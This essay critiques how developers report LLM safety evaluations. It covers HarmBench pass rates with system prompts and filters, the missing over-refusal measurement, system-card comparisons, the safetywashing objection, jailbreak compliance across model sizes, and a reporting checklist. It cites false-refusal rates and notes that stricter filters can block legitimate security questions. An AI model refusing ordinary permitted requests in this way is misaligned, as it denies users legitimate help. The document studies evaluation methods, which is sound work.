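| Setup | Passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 251 of 400 | 62.75% | 57.9–67.3% |
| New model, no system prompt | 217 of 400 | 54.25% | 49.4–59.1% |
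| New model with system prompt | 372 of 400 | 93.00% | 90.1–95.1% |
| New model with system prompt and filter | 393 of 400 | 98.25% | 96.4–99.1% |
| Cisco's earlier model, with its system prompt | 380 of 400 | 95.00% | 92.4–96.7% |

The system prompt raises the score on harmful prompts by 38.75 points, with a margin of error of 5.5. The filter adds 5.25 points, with a margin of 2.8 if we treat the two tests as unpaired. Both gains are larger than their margins of error, so they are real by this measure. The new model scores 2 points lower than the earlier one, which is within the margin of error.

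Without a system prompt, the new model scores 8.5 points lower than Llama 3.1 8B, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Yang and colleagues don't mention a system prompt for Llama, so comparing Llama's 62.75% with the new model's 93.00% or 95.00% probably mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the system prompt. A fair comparison would give Llama the same system prompt.

More seriously, the safety evaluation includes no harmless requests. A filter that only blocks text can't lower the pass rate on a fixed set of replies, even if it blocks the wrong ones. This matters especially for this model because security analysts constantly ask about malware, stolen passwords and ways to break into systems. Yang and colleagues tested the model's usefulness on 20 other benchmarks but don't report how often the system prompt and filter together block legitimate security questions.

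They describe the result with the filter as "near-complete protection against adversarial prompts", which is too strong. The safety section mentions only the 400 HarmBench prompts, with no jailbreak attacks, and doesn't name the judge. The result supports only the narrower claim that this setup rarely complies with direct harmful requests like those in HarmBench.

### What developers report about new models

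Some system cards report both kinds of error. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless replies to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. This is more informative than a refusal score alone, because a stricter threshold would improve the first result but worsen the second.

The Opus 5 card also states that the model performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of usage policy, child safety and user wellbeing. "Comparably" can mean that the models scored nearly the same on a large test, or that a small test was too imprecise to detect a difference. To show that the models are nearly equal, a developer can decide in advance how large a decline would matter, say 2 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. A difference of 0 ± 1 points would pass this check, but 0 ± 4 would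 not.

A card can also describe several products that share a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards, so a refusal rate for one may not apply to the other.

The system prompt can create a similar gap between products. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model got worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this. Developers who build products on the model write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit from the fix. Scores with and without the claude.ai prompt would show how much of the improvement comes from the model itself.

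OpenAI's warning not to compare scores across its successive system cards is useful, but it leaves readers with no way to measure progress. Running the old model on the new test would provide one, as long as the old model is still available.

### When a safety score follows general capability

A statistically solid gain can still be a by-product of a more capable model. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, raised this objection after finding that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability across models. If a score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can present general progress as progress on safety.

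The objection is much weaker for refusal of harmful requests than for, say, a test of factual accuracy, because a capable model can be trained to refuse or to comply. Chua and colleagues provide a small test of it. They measured two sizes of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5 before applying their defence:

| Model | Average attack score (lower is safer) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 | 10.9% |
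| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 | 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.523 | 0.4% |

Chua and colleagues write that larger models comply with jailbreaks more often because they understand the prompts better. Llama fits this pattern, but the larger Qwen is safer than the smaller one. False refusals fell with size in both families, so they may depend more directly on capability than jailbreak compliance does. Four models are far too few to settle either question.

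*ShallowDefend* offers a different kind of check. The decision-reward version doubled Qwen3 8B's average safety score while its average on six capability tests barely moved, from 65.0% to 64.6%. Greater capability therefore can't explain the gain. (The capability tests bypass the chat format in which the defence operates, so they can't show whether the defence makes the model less useful in conversation.)

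To check a new model, an evaluator can plot safety scores against capability scores for many models and see whether the new one scores higher on safety than others of similar capability. Ten models are too few, because a measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

A safety gain that comes from greater capability still benefits users if the model gives fewer harmful answers. But it isn't evidence that a particular safety method worked. More dangerous failures may also offset the gain, since a more capable model's harmful answers are more likely to be correct.

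### A reporting checklist

| What to report | The error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Numbers of prompts improved and worsened, with an interval for the difference that accounts for clusters | A gain that comes from chance or from near-copies of one request |
| The smallest gain the test could reliably detect | A claim of "no difference" from a test that was too small or too easy |
| How many versions and benchmarks the developer tried, and the score on prompts not used to choose among them | A lucky result presented as typical |
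| Training runs and settings for every method, including competitors | A lucky run, or a competitor with poor settings |
| False refusals under the same system prompt and filters | A stricter threshold presented as better recognition of harm |
| Human labels for a random sample of each model's replies | A gain created by the judge |
| Prompt list, judge, system prompt, temperature, maximum length and number of tries, identical for both models | A change in the test presented as a change in the model |
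| Results for both models on prompts written after their training ended | A gain limited to prompts that the new model has seen |
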